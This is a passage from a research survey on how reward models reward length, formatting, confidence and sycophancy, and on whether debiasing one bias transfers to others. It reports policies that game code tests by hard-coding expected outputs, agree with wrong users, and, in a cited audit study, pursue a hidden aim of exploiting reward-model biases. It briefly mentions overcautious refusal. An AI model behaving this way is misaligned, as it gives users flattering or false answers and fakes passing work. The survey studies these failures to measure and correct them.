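Lengthening an answer by adding facts changes both features at once, so comparing $s_{11}$ with $s_{00}$ gives only the sum of the two effects. The interaction measures whether the effect of one feature depends on the other. If a reward model gave higher scores only to answers that were both long and detailed, the interaction would be large, and it would be inaccurate to treat length and detail as separate biases.

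The design also suits a held-out test. The detail effect comes from comparing answers of equal length, so it measures partial reliance. An evaluator can check whether this effect changes after the reward model is trained against length bias.

The following answers to the question "What year did the *Titanic* sink?" show the four combinations of length and detail. The short answers have 12 words each, and the long ones have 23.

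| | No unneeded facts | Two unneeded facts |
|---|---|---|
| Short | The answer to your question is that the Titanic sank in 1912. | The Titanic, built in Belfast, sank in 1912 on its maiden voyage. |
| Long | You asked about the year in which the Titanic sank, and the answer to this particular question is that it sank in 1912. | You asked about the year in which the Titanic sank, and this ship, built in Belfast, sank in 1912 on its maiden voyage. |

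The long version without extra facts is grammatical but irritating to read, because it has to be padded with filler. The short version with many facts can be impossible to write, since no 50-word answer can state 20 separate facts in normal sentences. The design therefore works best with moderate contrasts, such as 60 against 120 words and four against seven facts. These contrasts can show whether a reward model responds to modest amounts of extra detail, but not how it treats very long, very detailed answers, where length and detail are hardest to separate.

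The experiments by Hu and colleagues come closest to this design. Their tripled answers were longer but added no information, while their concise and detailed answers differed in both length and information. They did not include answers that were short but detailed.

Evaluators can also look for the combinations in existing data. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tests models that judge answers about images. It measures length bias as accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right minus accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is, and measures a bias toward informative answers in a similar way. But the more informative answer is usually the longer one, so the two splits contain many of the same pairs. Splitting by both features at once would separate the two biases, if enough pairs had the rare combinations.

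**Formatting and organization.** A script can remove bold type, bullets and heading marks without changing the words, so varying the formatting doesn't require a language model. To vary organization, a writer can reorder or regroup the same sentences. Orderly text with or without markup is easy to produce, as is disorderly plain text, but disorderly text with markup is harder. Bullets in a random order look natural when the order doesn't matter, but then the answer isn't disorganized. Headings over the wrong paragraphs do disorganize it, but they also mislead the reader, which lowers the answer's quality. Tables can't be part of the design because they are hard to read without their layout.

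The benchmark *RM-Bench* (2024) has three versions of each correct and incorrect answer: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. It compares every correct version with every incorrect one, for nine comparisons in total. The two detailed versions isolate formatting fairly well. The concise and detailed versions differ in both length and detail, and no version is concise with Markdown, so the benchmark can't show whether Markdown has the same effect in a short answer. It also doesn't vary organization separately. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a language model produced the concise and plain-text versions by rewriting formatted originals. Comparisons with the originals can therefore reflect side effects of the rewriting, which a second rewrite would help cancel.

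The benchmark's summary scores also combine style features that its design can separate. Its "hard" score averages the three comparisons in which the correct answer has the plainer style. In the BiasReducer experiments, Liu and colleagues found an average hard score of 52.5 percent for five reward models, and only 26 percent on chat questions. A low score could come from a preference for length, detail or markup. To find out which, an evaluator should report the three comparisons separately.

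**Confidence and sycophancy.** These features are the easiest pair to vary independently, at least when sycophancy means agreement, because people ordinarily agree and disagree in both firm and hedged wording. But common edits change both features, as "Yes, you are right." did in Wang and colleagues' experiment. The examples of sycophancy from Bharadwaj and colleagues and from JudgeBiasBench contain similar phrases, "You're absolutely right" and "You are absolutely correct".

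An evaluator can vary agreement by changing the user's message and keeping the reply fixed. Suppose one user says, "I think the *Titanic* sank in 1911", and another says, "I think the *Titanic* sank in 1912." The reply "It definitely sank in 1912" disagrees with the first user and agrees with the second, and the same reply with 1911 does the reverse. Let $a$ be the amount a reward model adds to the score for agreement and $c$ the amount it adds for the correct year. The agreeing reply then outscores the disagreeing one by $a-c$ for the mistaken user and by $a+c$ for the correct user. The average of these differences is $a$, so the effect of correctness cancels. This assumes that agreement adds the same amount whether the user is right or wrong, but a well-trained reward model might reasonably score it differently in the two cases.

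To test confidence as well, the evaluator repeats the comparison with "It may have sunk in 1912" and "It may have sunk in 1911". The difference in score between the firm and hedged versions of the same reply measures the effect of confidence with agreement fixed. Firmness makes a correct reply better but a wrong one worse, so the evaluator should report results for correct and wrong replies separately. Neither Bharadwaj and colleagues nor JudgeBiasBench used this design.

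Flattery can be combined with uncertainty naturally enough, as in "Great question, though I'm not sure of the answer," but it is harder to vary on its own because praise always adds words. A suitable control would add a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "You asked about the *Titanic*." Disagreement also tends to add length, because people expect a reason when someone contradicts them. A one-sentence contradiction of someone's account of a family quarrel would sound rude, and a reward model might give it a lower score for rudeness rather than for disagreeing. In such cases, the evaluator can add a reason of similar length to the agreeing reply, which keeps length fixed but makes the agreement more thoughtful than most sycophantic replies.

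## What reward model activations show

Comparing the scores of two versions of an answer can show that a reward model responds to a feature, but not how. A reward model that gives lower scores to both long and hedged answers could do so through one internal response or two unrelated ones. To find out which, researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it turns the text into a score. Under this approach, two biases belong in one family if the reward model represents them in the same way.

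Most reward models condense the prompt and answer into a vector $h$, often of several thousand numbers, and then compute the score as $s=w^\top h+b$, where the weights $w$ are called the reward head. If making answers longer tends to shift $h$ in a particular direction, that is the length direction.

### Building and removing a direction

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five reward models and tried to remove them by deleting directions. Three of the models come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one comes from the research institute AllenAI, and the oldest uses the language model DeBERTa. For each bias, the researchers collected $n_+$ answers with the feature and $n_-$ answers without it. The difference between the average activations, scaled to length 1, is the probe:

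$$p=\operatorname{normalize}\Big(\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i h_i^+-\frac{1}{n_-}\sum_j h_j^-\Big).$$

They then subtracted from each answer's activations whatever lay along the probe:

$$h_{\text{null}}=h-\alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

In nearly all their experiments $\alpha$ was 1, which removes the direction completely.

With a linear reward head, this has the same effect as replacing $w$ with $w'=w-(w^\top p)\,p$. If $q$ is the direction for a second bias, also of length 1, the score's response to it becomes

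$$w'^\top q = w^\top q-(w^\top p)(p^\top q).$$

The last factor, $p^\top q$, is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For a score that responds equally to both biases, removing the first cuts the response to the second by 80 percent when the cosine is 0.8 and by 10 percent when it is 0.1. A withheld bias with a high cosine to a trained one is therefore likely to be a relabeled variant of it. But the cosine isn't enough by itself, because a reward model can represent a feature without using it. In that case, $w^\top p$ is zero and removing the feature's direction changes no scores.

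### Length, hedging and agreement

Fein and colleagues do not report the cosines between their biases, but they do show how each bias responds to removal.

The test for length bias used mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer, averaging 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is the original or the verbose rewrite. DeBERTa chose the correct answer much more often when it was verbose. The four newer models chose it less often when it was verbose, perhaps because their developers had tried to train out the usual preference for length.

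The hedging test compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" on four sets of questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged. Removing the hedging direction almost eliminated this loss and preserved useful information. Before the removal, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer on MMLU exam questions more than 98 percent of the time, whether or not it could identify that answer. After the removal, it preferred the direct version 65 percent of the time when it could identify the answer and 34 percent when it could not.

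The sycophancy prompts included a user's suggestion ("I think the answer is…"). The test used only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models agreed with it in 24 to 63 percent of cases.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer | Accuracy, verbose correct answer | Verbose, after removal | Points lost to hedging | Points lost, after removal | Agrees with wrong user |
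|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 9.4 | −3.6 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 30.6 | −1.5 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.1 | 1.8 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 22.6 | 0.5 | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 27.1 | 0.8 | 31% |

Removing the direction for agreement worked badly. On BigBench's reasoning tasks, the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B agreed with wrong users fell from 37 to 16 percent. But on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, its agreement with users who were right fell further, from 57 to 17 percent. On GSM8K, the AllenAI model agreed with wrong users more often after the removal.

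### Two classes of bias

Fein and colleagues use these results to divide biases into two classes. Biases are low-complexity if removing a direction largely fixes them, as it does for length, hedging and position. High-complexity biases, which include sycophancy and a preference for text that resembles the writing of particular language models, are harder to fix this way.

Confidence and sycophancy fall into different classes because a few words can mark an answer as hedged whatever the prompt, while agreement depends on both the answer and the user's message. Whether agreement is good depends on whether the user is right. The agreement probe compares answers that match the user's suggestion with answers that don't, so it covers both helpful and harmful agreement.

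As further evidence, the researchers trained a classifier to separate two groups of answers by their activations, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. They measured each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For hedging, the AUC was 0.81 to 1.00 before removal and 0.52 to 0.56 afterward. For sycophancy, it was only 0.49 to 0.77 before removal.

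This comparison is misleading because the hedging classifier separated answers with the feature from answers without it, while the sycophancy classifier separated agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one. The sycophancy classifier's low AUC suggests that the final activations contain little easily read information about whether the user was right, but reward models may still have a direction for agreement. The AUCs for writing style, a high-complexity bias, also resemble those for position, a low-complexity one.

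Linear edits can sometimes reduce sycophancy. With BiasReducer, Liu and colleagues edited the reward head of one model along several bias directions and trained two policies on the edited model's scores. Sycophancy, as measured by an LLM judge, was lower than with training on the original scores, falling from 0.08 to 0.04 for one policy and from 0.11 to 0.03 for the other. There was no real loss of quality. They did not report agreement with right and wrong users separately, so the edit may have reduced both.

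The two classes describe how hard a bias is to fix, which makes them unsuitable as bias families. Length and hedging share a class, but their directions could be perpendicular. The classes are more useful for interpreting failures. If a method that removes directions is trained on length and fails on sycophancy, it may fail because sycophancy is hard to remove this way, so the failure is weak evidence about how closely the two biases are related.

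### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether language models represent the two kinds of sycophancy, agreement and flattery, separately. They used arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model could answer correctly on its own, and independently varied whether the user's claim was right and whether the answer praised the user. From these they computed difference-of-means directions for agreement with a false claim, agreement with a true claim, and praise.

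In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30 onward. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout, with cosines below 0.2.

Vennemeyer and colleagues then added multiples of each direction to the activations while the model wrote, a technique called steering. Steering Qwen3-30B toward false agreement changed the rate of that behavior by 16.6 points on average across layers, and that of the most affected other behavior by 1.0. Steering Llama-3.1-8B toward praise was less selective, changing the rate of praise by 38.8 points and that of the most affected other behavior by 7.9. Deleting the directions for praise left both kinds of agreement as easy to detect as before.

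This is good evidence against treating sycophancy as one family. By this standard, an evaluator could train a method on agreement with false claims and hold out flattery as a new bias. The case for separating agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones is weaker, because the two also differ in whether the answer is correct, so the direction that distinguishes them may partly represent truth. Flattery doesn't have this problem, because the praise accompanied both true and false answers.

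But these models were writing answers rather than scoring them. A reward model may inherit the same directions from its base language model, but training on preferences can change how they affect the score. The results also depend on the layer, and Fein and colleagues examined only the final one, which may be one reason they found so little separation between agreement with users who were right and agreement with users who were wrong.

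The separation also doesn't guarantee that flattery stays held out. Earlier researchers had steered "sycophancy" as a whole, and Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the directions for both agreement and praise. A training example such as "You're absolutely right, great point" contains both, so an evaluator has to check a method's training examples for flattery.

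### Is formatting one feature?

Sun, Yu and colleagues (*SteerRM*, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for formatting in reward model activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and many of these features respond to something recognizable. They had a language model write 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one version in Markdown and one in plain text, and picked the features whose activity increased most strongly and consistently for Markdown.

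Several separate features respond to formatting. One in layer 3 responds to the asterisks that mark bold type, and others respond to list markers, headings or the marks around blocks of code. Most of the top 100 features were in layers 1 to 3, but the search covered only the first ten of 32 layers because the autoencoders, which came from the base language model, worked poorly in later layers of the reward models.

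Sun and colleagues switched off the top ten features in six reward models and tested them on RM-Bench. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the fancier style. It fell by 5.1 points on the easy ones, where the correct answer has the fancier style, and by 1.0 point when the styles matched. They switched off all ten features together, so the results don't show whether a preference for lists would remain if only the features for bold type were switched off. Later layers may also combine the separate signals into a general preference for formatted text. The number of features is a poor guide to the number of bias families, since a larger dictionary tends to divide the same concept into more features.

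In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) studied individual neurons in two reward models. The features they examined were length, the number of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type and overlap (the share of an answer's words that also appear in the prompt). For each feature, they listed the neurons whose activity correlated with it most strongly, positively or negatively. They then fixed every listed neuron's activity at its median value.

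Most of the listed neurons were in early layers. Those for length were mainly in the query projections, the part of the attention mechanism that determines which earlier words the model uses. Those for the other features were often in the up and gate projections, which process one token at a time. This fits the idea that a reward model detects length from the whole text and punctuation or markup from individual tokens.

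The separate lists of neurons are only weak evidence for separate families, because Shinoda and colleagues do not report how many neurons appear on more than one list. They calculate the total number of neurons changed by adding up the sizes of the lists, as if there were no overlap. Some overlap is likely, since longer answers usually have more paragraphs and a neuron that tracks one will tend to track the other. The sizes of the lists are also weak evidence about the biases. In one model, the method used 10,000 neurons for length and 100 for bold type, but the researchers chose these numbers by searching for good benchmark results.

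The effects on accuracy were small. On pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraph breaks, accuracy fell by about one point in both models, although the correction should have raised it. The researchers suspect that the corrections for different biases interfered with one another.

A comparison with a simple length penalty gives some evidence that length and exclamation marks are separate biases. When a policy was trained on one reward model's preferences with the penalty, its answers became shorter, but the average number of exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66. With the other reward model, the average did not change.

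Shinoda and colleagues also say their method can reduce unknown biases, because it suppressed unnecessary lists, which were not among the five features. Their evidence is a pair of answers to the prompt "Who is Larry Page?", one with nine list items and one with six. Even with more examples, lists would be a doubtful case of an unknown bias, because they often appear with paragraph breaks and bold labels, which the method did target.

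### Why directions are hard to compare

A probe's direction depends on the examples used to compute it. To produce the verbose answers, Fein and colleagues told a language model to "add more explanation" and "include additional context", so their length probe also measures detail. In the earlier example, the score weights length and detail equally, and the rewrite adds one unit of length and 0.8 units of detail. If the reward model represents the two features along perpendicular directions, the probe's direction lies between them, and removing it cuts the score's response to detail by 88 percent. The hedging probe has a milder version of this problem because the hedged answers are seven words longer.

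The hedging probe captured more than one phrase. When removing it changed which answer a reward model preferred on RewardBench 2, GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as more uncertain on average (3.3 versus 2.4 on a ten-point scale). The length probe was less consistent. On the same benchmark, removing it cut the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but raised it from 0.37 to 0.44 for the AllenAI model.

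Even the sign of a bias can differ between reward models. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) found that a Skywork model marked down confident and formatted answers while ArmoRM favored them, although each test used only two pairs. The sign can also change between data sets. The AllenAI model marks down verbose answers on GSM8K, but in JudgeBiasBench it was the most susceptible to length of the three models described earlier. Reward models rely on shared features to different degrees. When Sun and colleagues took formatting features identified in a Skywork model and switched them off in Tulu, another model with the same base, Tulu's accuracy on the hard comparisons rose 28 points but its overall accuracy fell 6.5 points.

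The most serious problem is that a shared direction may represent quality. In the Skywork model that Nadaf studied, the directions for confidence and for hedging both pointed partly the same way as the reward head, with cosines of 0.26 and 0.25. One of these cosines would be negative if the two directions were opposite ends of one scale, so both sets of examples may have contrasted better answers with worse ones. In the same model, the directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity all had cosines of at least 0.53 with one another. A cosine of 0.5 between two biases could therefore reflect only a shared link to quality.

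Removing a direction can remove useful information. When Fein and colleagues added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer, the level that Skywork-Llama-8B preferred correlated at 0.35 with whether the model could identify the correct answer. Fully removing the confidence directions reduced this correlation to 0.13. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, the same removal raised it from 0.18 to 0.39, so the directions mostly carried useful information in Skywork-Llama-8B and bias in Skywork-Qwen-8B.

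Sun and colleagues saw a larger drop in overall RM-Bench accuracy, to between 48 and 60 percent, when they subtracted the average difference between Markdown and plain answers from the activations in each targeted layer. They attribute the drop to the mixing of format and quality. It may also have occurred because subtracting the same amount from every answer, formatted or not, pushed the activations outside their normal range.

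A direction that predicts a behavior may also fail to control it. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier study by Genadi and colleagues in which probes could detect sycophancy but steering along a probe's direction had limited success. Nadaf similarly found that the parts of a reward model that seemed to contribute most to a score were generally not the parts whose replacement changed it most, although this comparison used only one pair of answers for each quality tested.

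An evaluator can reduce these problems by computing directions from the crossed answers described earlier and by choosing answers of similar quality. The evaluator could compute each direction from two separate data sets and apply a version of Campbell and Fiske's test, in which the two length directions should have a higher cosine with each other than with either detail direction. The evaluator should also compare length with sycophancy and confidence, which Lamparth and colleagues consider the features most likely to be affected by a length correction. Even if the directions are distinct, the evaluator has to remove one and measure whether the partial reliance on the other changes.

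## Whether training against one bias changes another

Evaluators can use definitions, correlations and activations to predict whether a correction for one bias will carry over to another, an effect called transfer. Training against the first bias and then measuring the second shows whether transfer occurs. This is the most direct evidence of where one bias family ends and another begins. Such evidence is scarce because most researchers report how a correction affects its target and overall accuracy, but not how it affects other biases.

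### Sycophancy, length and code gaming

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured transfer among three behaviors in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*: sycophancy, length and code gaming. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees. Length is the average number of tokens in an answer. Code gaming means passing the visible tests without solving the problem, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program.

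For each behavior they trained a detector, a small network that reads the reward model's activations and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is good and not exploitative. During reinforcement learning they multiplied the score by a power of this probability:

$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y)=r(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=2$, the value used for sycophancy and length, an answer the detector rates at 0.9 keeps 81 percent of its score, and one rated at 0.2 keeps 4 percent.

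Each detector had an AUC between 0.79 and 0.84 (0.5 is chance) on the behavior it was trained to detect. Detectors transferred well between sycophancy and length (AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77) but poorly to or from code gaming (0.55 to 0.62). The policies trained with these detectors followed a similar pattern.

| Detector trained on | Sycophancy | Length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
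| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

The detector trained on sycophancy shortened answers almost as much as the one trained on length. Beigi and colleagues conclude that a detector trained on either behavior works for both, but that code gaming requires its own training data. If so, length would be a poor family to hold out when evaluating a method trained against sycophancy.

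The training examples weaken this conclusion. Each detector learned to distinguish answers that annotators preferred from high-scoring answers by a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model. Both groups answered prompts from the same distribution, but Beigi and colleagues do not describe matching the answers by length. If the exploitative answers in the sycophancy data were also longer, the sycophancy detector could have learned to penalize length directly. Its success on length would then come from this unintended difference in the examples and would provide little evidence about how the reward model treats agreement.

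The choice of behaviors is another limitation. Sycophancy and length both concern prose, while code gaming concerns programs, so the weak transfer to code gaming could be due to the difference between prose and code as easily as to a difference between kinds of bias. Testing a third bias found in prose, such as formatting, would help separate the two explanations.

Beigi and colleagues also measured how exploitation spreads from one behavior to another, and the results suggest a different grouping. Training a policy to game code raised its sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, and training one on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2 to 28.3 percent, even though the two behaviors looked nearly unrelated in the detector results. The detector results are more relevant to a held-out test of a reward model because they depend on how the reward model represents the answers, while the spread of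 exploitation may depend on habits that the policy picks up.

### How much of this transfer is specific?

A correction can reduce a bias without responding to it at all. Anything that weakens optimization keeps the policy closer to its starting point, where it was less sycophantic, wrote shorter answers and rarely gamed code. To see how much transfer comes from this, one can compare the detectors with corrections that contain no information about a particular bias. A convenient measure is the share of the increase caused by reinforcement learning that a correction removes:

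$$\text{share removed}=\frac{b_{\text{uncorrected}}-b_{\text{corrected}}}{b_{\text{uncorrected}}-b_{\text{start}}},$$

where $b$ is the amount of the behavior and $b_{\text{start}}$ is its value before reinforcement learning. The table applies this formula to the figures from Beigi and colleagues. The starting values of 36.2 percent, 148 tokens and 4.2 percent are those of Llama-2-7B, which the transfer experiment appears to have used.

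| Correction | Sycophancy | Length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for drift only | 40% | 38% | 23% |
| Detector trained on random bad examples (Llama-3.1-8B) | 55% | 52% | 33% |
| Detector trained on code gaming | 49% | 51% | 73% |
| Detector trained on length | 84% | 93% | 17% |
| Detector trained on sycophancy | 94% | 85% | 23% |

The detector trained on random bad examples had an average AUC of only 0.58, yet it removed about half of the added sycophancy and length. This is probably because multiplying scores by a number below 1 has the same effect as a heavier penalty for drift.

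Beigi and colleagues describe the transfer to and from code gaming as weaker but still meaningful, but possibly none of it is specific to the biases involved. The detectors trained on length and sycophancy reduced code gaming no more than the drift penalty did, and the detector trained on code gaming did about as well on length and sycophancy as the detector trained on random examples.

The transfer between sycophancy and length exceeds these baselines by roughly 30 points or more. This is evidence of a specific link, though a weaker one than it appears from the raw figures. The comparison is rough, since it combines separate experiments and two language models, and the published tables include no margins of error.

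### A penalty on length alone

Lamparth and colleagues tested a much narrower correction. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the scores of a Skywork reward model, minus a penalty proportional to the number of tokens $n$:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100}.$$

They used three values of $\lambda$ and trained four policies with each. The table gives the averages.

| | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
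|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended and did not affect multiple-choice accuracy. But the policy answered far fewer open questions correctly and became slightly more confident. Neither change appeared without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause them. Sycophancy, in the last row, showed no clear trend.

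Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as bias substitution. Hedging adds words, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to prefer confident answers. The policy can therefore recover some of the lost reward by sounding more certain.

The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, so the policy became overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. Lamparth and colleagues also did not test whether the reward model favored stated confidence in the policy's own answers. The accuracy figure at the strongest penalty is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.52.

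The experiment nevertheless shows that a correction can change a policy's behavior without changing how the reward responds to anything but length. Two answers of equal length lose the same amount to the length penalty, so the difference between their scores stays the same. A held-out test of confidence that used pairs of equal length would therefore find no transfer, even though the policies became more confident. This result is a practical counterpart to the theorem on bias substitution described earlier.

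The side effects of a length penalty also vary. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025) that used a similar penalty with different policies and a different reward model. The remaining problem there was overcautious refusal, though the evidence was examples rather than measurements. In the experiment by Shinoda and colleagues, a length penalty led one policy but not another to use more exclamation marks. These differences make it hard to use the side effects of any one run to establish a fixed list of biases linked to length.

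### Why the two studies disagree about sycophancy

Training against length reduced sycophancy by 30 percentage points in one study and had no clear effect in the other, by Lamparth and colleagues. Noise is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95 percent interval for sycophancy in the Lamparth experiment ran from 54 to 66 percent at the strongest penalty, so a 30-point drop would have been obvious. Measurement is also unlikely to explain the difference, because both teams tested whether a policy gives up a correct answer when the user objects.

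A better explanation is that reinforcement learning added different amounts of bias to the two policies. In the study by Beigi and colleagues, it doubled sycophancy and more than doubled the length of answers. In the other study, reinforcement learning without a penalty added only 12 tokens to the average answer, and sycophancy fell slightly, if it changed at all, so there was no added sycophancy for a length correction to remove.

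The corrections also differed in what they could respond to. A token penalty responds only to the number of tokens, whereas a detector trained on whole answers can respond to anything that distinguishes the good examples from the bad ones, including agreement, tone and general signs that a policy was optimized for a high score. If the bad examples for length were also more sycophantic, the length detector was partly detecting sycophancy.

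The relationship between length and sycophancy may differ between the two sets of answers. Lamparth and colleagues note that the length exploit in the other study was verbosity, whereas the sycophantic answers in their Reddit data were shorter than the rest. They also cite an experiment in which training a model to sound warmer increased sycophancy while shortening answers from 877 to 734 characters. Discounting length would favor sycophantic answers where they are short.

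Both results could therefore be correct. Measuring how much a correction for length alone reduces sycophancy would require applying it where sycophancy is high. Beigi and colleagues nearly did this when they compared their method with ODIN, an earlier method that separates length from quality inside the reward model. For Llama-2-7B, ODIN reduced sycophancy from 71.8 to 52.3 percent, removing 55 percent of the increase. The drift penalty alone removed 40 percent. ODIN also lowered the policy's helpfulness score from 77.4 to 64.1, more than the drift penalty did, so part of its advantage may come from weaker optimization. If they used ODIN in its usual form, correcting for length probably had only a modest specific effect on sycophancy, even where sycophancy was high.

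### Corrections measured bias by bias

Other debiasing experiments covered more biases but reported less about transfer. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models against each of their five biases. They took pairs in which neither answer showed the bias and had GPT-4o add it to the answer annotators had rejected. They then trained the reward model to prefer the chosen answer to the altered one.

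The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, because the models had not favored either feature more than people did.

The similar improvements for vagueness and jargon don't show that the two belong in the same family, because each model was tested only on the bias it was trained against. Measuring transfer would require a five-by-five table, with a row for each bias trained against and a column for each bias tested. The published figures fill only the diagonal. Filling the other 20 cells would take fairly little work, since the fine-tuned models and test pairs already exist. Those results would show, for example, whether a reward model trained against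 jargon also stops favoring longer answers.

The results for sycophancy also show how a held-out test can mislead. These reward models chose the sycophantic answer less often than people did, so a method that further reduced their preference for it would increase their disagreement with people. An evaluator looking only at disagreement would record a failure, even though the correction had carried over. Evaluators need to know the direction of the original bias before they can judge whether a change in it is good or bad.

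*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* describes a larger training experiment but reports only results averaged over all bias types. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote additional bad answers that contained subtle errors and a prominent bias cue. With the same loss function and Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, cues overturned 33.3 percent of correct verdicts after training on ordinary preference data, 29.6 percent after adding the OffsetBias data, and 14.4 percent after adding the new examples.

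OffsetBias targets a different list of biases, so its data give a rough idea of transfer. Training on its data produced about a fifth of the improvement that the targeted examples did. Even this may overstate transfer, since length and concreteness appear on both lists and the average doesn't show which types improved.

Some improvement on a bias test also comes from training without biased examples. For an LLM judge based on the same model, such training reduced the share of overturned verdicts from 26.9 to 20.7 percent, and including biased examples reduced it to 10.8 percent. More than a third of the total improvement therefore came from general training.

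The trained reward models may also have learned to treat the cues as signs of a bad answer. The version based on Llama-3.1-8B was right on 77.2 percent of the original pairs and 83.7 percent of the pairs with cues added. In most of the test types, the cue is in the worse answer, so a reward model that marks down every answer with a cue has an advantage. The same shortcut would help on a held-out bias with a similar cue. An evaluator can detect this shortcut by including pairs in which the better answer has the cue.

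Averages could hide such a problem for gender and race. The identity cues appeared in bad answers during training but appear in good answers in the benchmark. A reward model that had learned to give lower scores to answers with identity cues would get worse on these two types while its overall benchmark score improved.

The drop in sycophancy with BiasReducer, described earlier, is no clearer as evidence of transfer, because the edit removed several bias directions together.

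### Transfer without a shared feature

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on documents describing 52 invented reward model biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit all but five of these biases. The model also exploited withheld biases, although this training had never rewarded it for doing so.

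The model had read about the withheld biases in the documents. It seems to have learned a general aim, to do whatever it believes reward models score highly. Putting chocolate in recipes shares no feature with most of the other biases on the list. If transfer alone defined families, all 52 biases would belong to one family, which would be useless for predicting how a correction to a reward model's score would spread to other biases.

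This experiment used a policy rather than a reward model, and the biases were fictional. But it may help explain why exploitation spreads between sycophancy and code gaming, which also seem to have little in common. Transfer between policies can come from a shared aim, while transfer between corrections to a reward model is more likely to come from shared features or a shared internal response. Evaluators who want to group reward model biases should therefore measure transfer in the reward model's scores first.

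### The circularity

Using transfer to define families creates a logical problem. Let $T$ be the biases a method trains on and $w$ the withheld bias. Let $\Delta_m(w)$ be the amount by which method $m$, trained only on $T$, reduces the reward model's partial reliance on $w$. Suppose that an evaluator counts $w$ as new only if training on $T$ leaves it alone:

$$w \text{ is new} \iff \Delta_m(w)=0.$$

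The method passes the held-out test if it reduces the withheld bias, which means $\Delta_m(w)>0$. But if a bias counts as distinct only when training against other biases leaves it unchanged, no method can pass the test on a distinct bias. Any reduction would prove that the withheld bias was a relabeled variant. Allowing a little transfer, up to $\varepsilon$, doesn't help much, because no method could then reduce a distinct bias by more than $\varepsilon$.

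Few evaluators would adopt this rule openly, but those who revise families after seeing the results can easily apply it by accident. In the test by Yin and colleagues, for example, an evaluator could see the gains on authority and then decide to count authority as a form of bandwagon. An evaluator who favored the method could instead find reasons to exclude formatting.

### Judging novelty by a narrow correction

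One reply is to judge novelty with a different correction from the one under test. A narrow correction $n$ is a fix aimed only at the named biases in $T$, with no component meant to make it generalize. The evaluator measures how far it reduces the withheld bias and then asks whether the method does better:

$$w \text{ is new relative to } n \text{ if } \Delta_n(w)\approx 0,$$
$$m \text{ passes if } \Delta_m(w)>\max\big(0,\Delta_n(w)\big).$$

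The two conditions do not contradict each other because they concern different corrections. The second condition includes zero because a narrow correction can worsen the withheld bias, as the length penalty may have done to the confidence bias. A method that only avoided this damage would beat the narrow correction without removing any bias.

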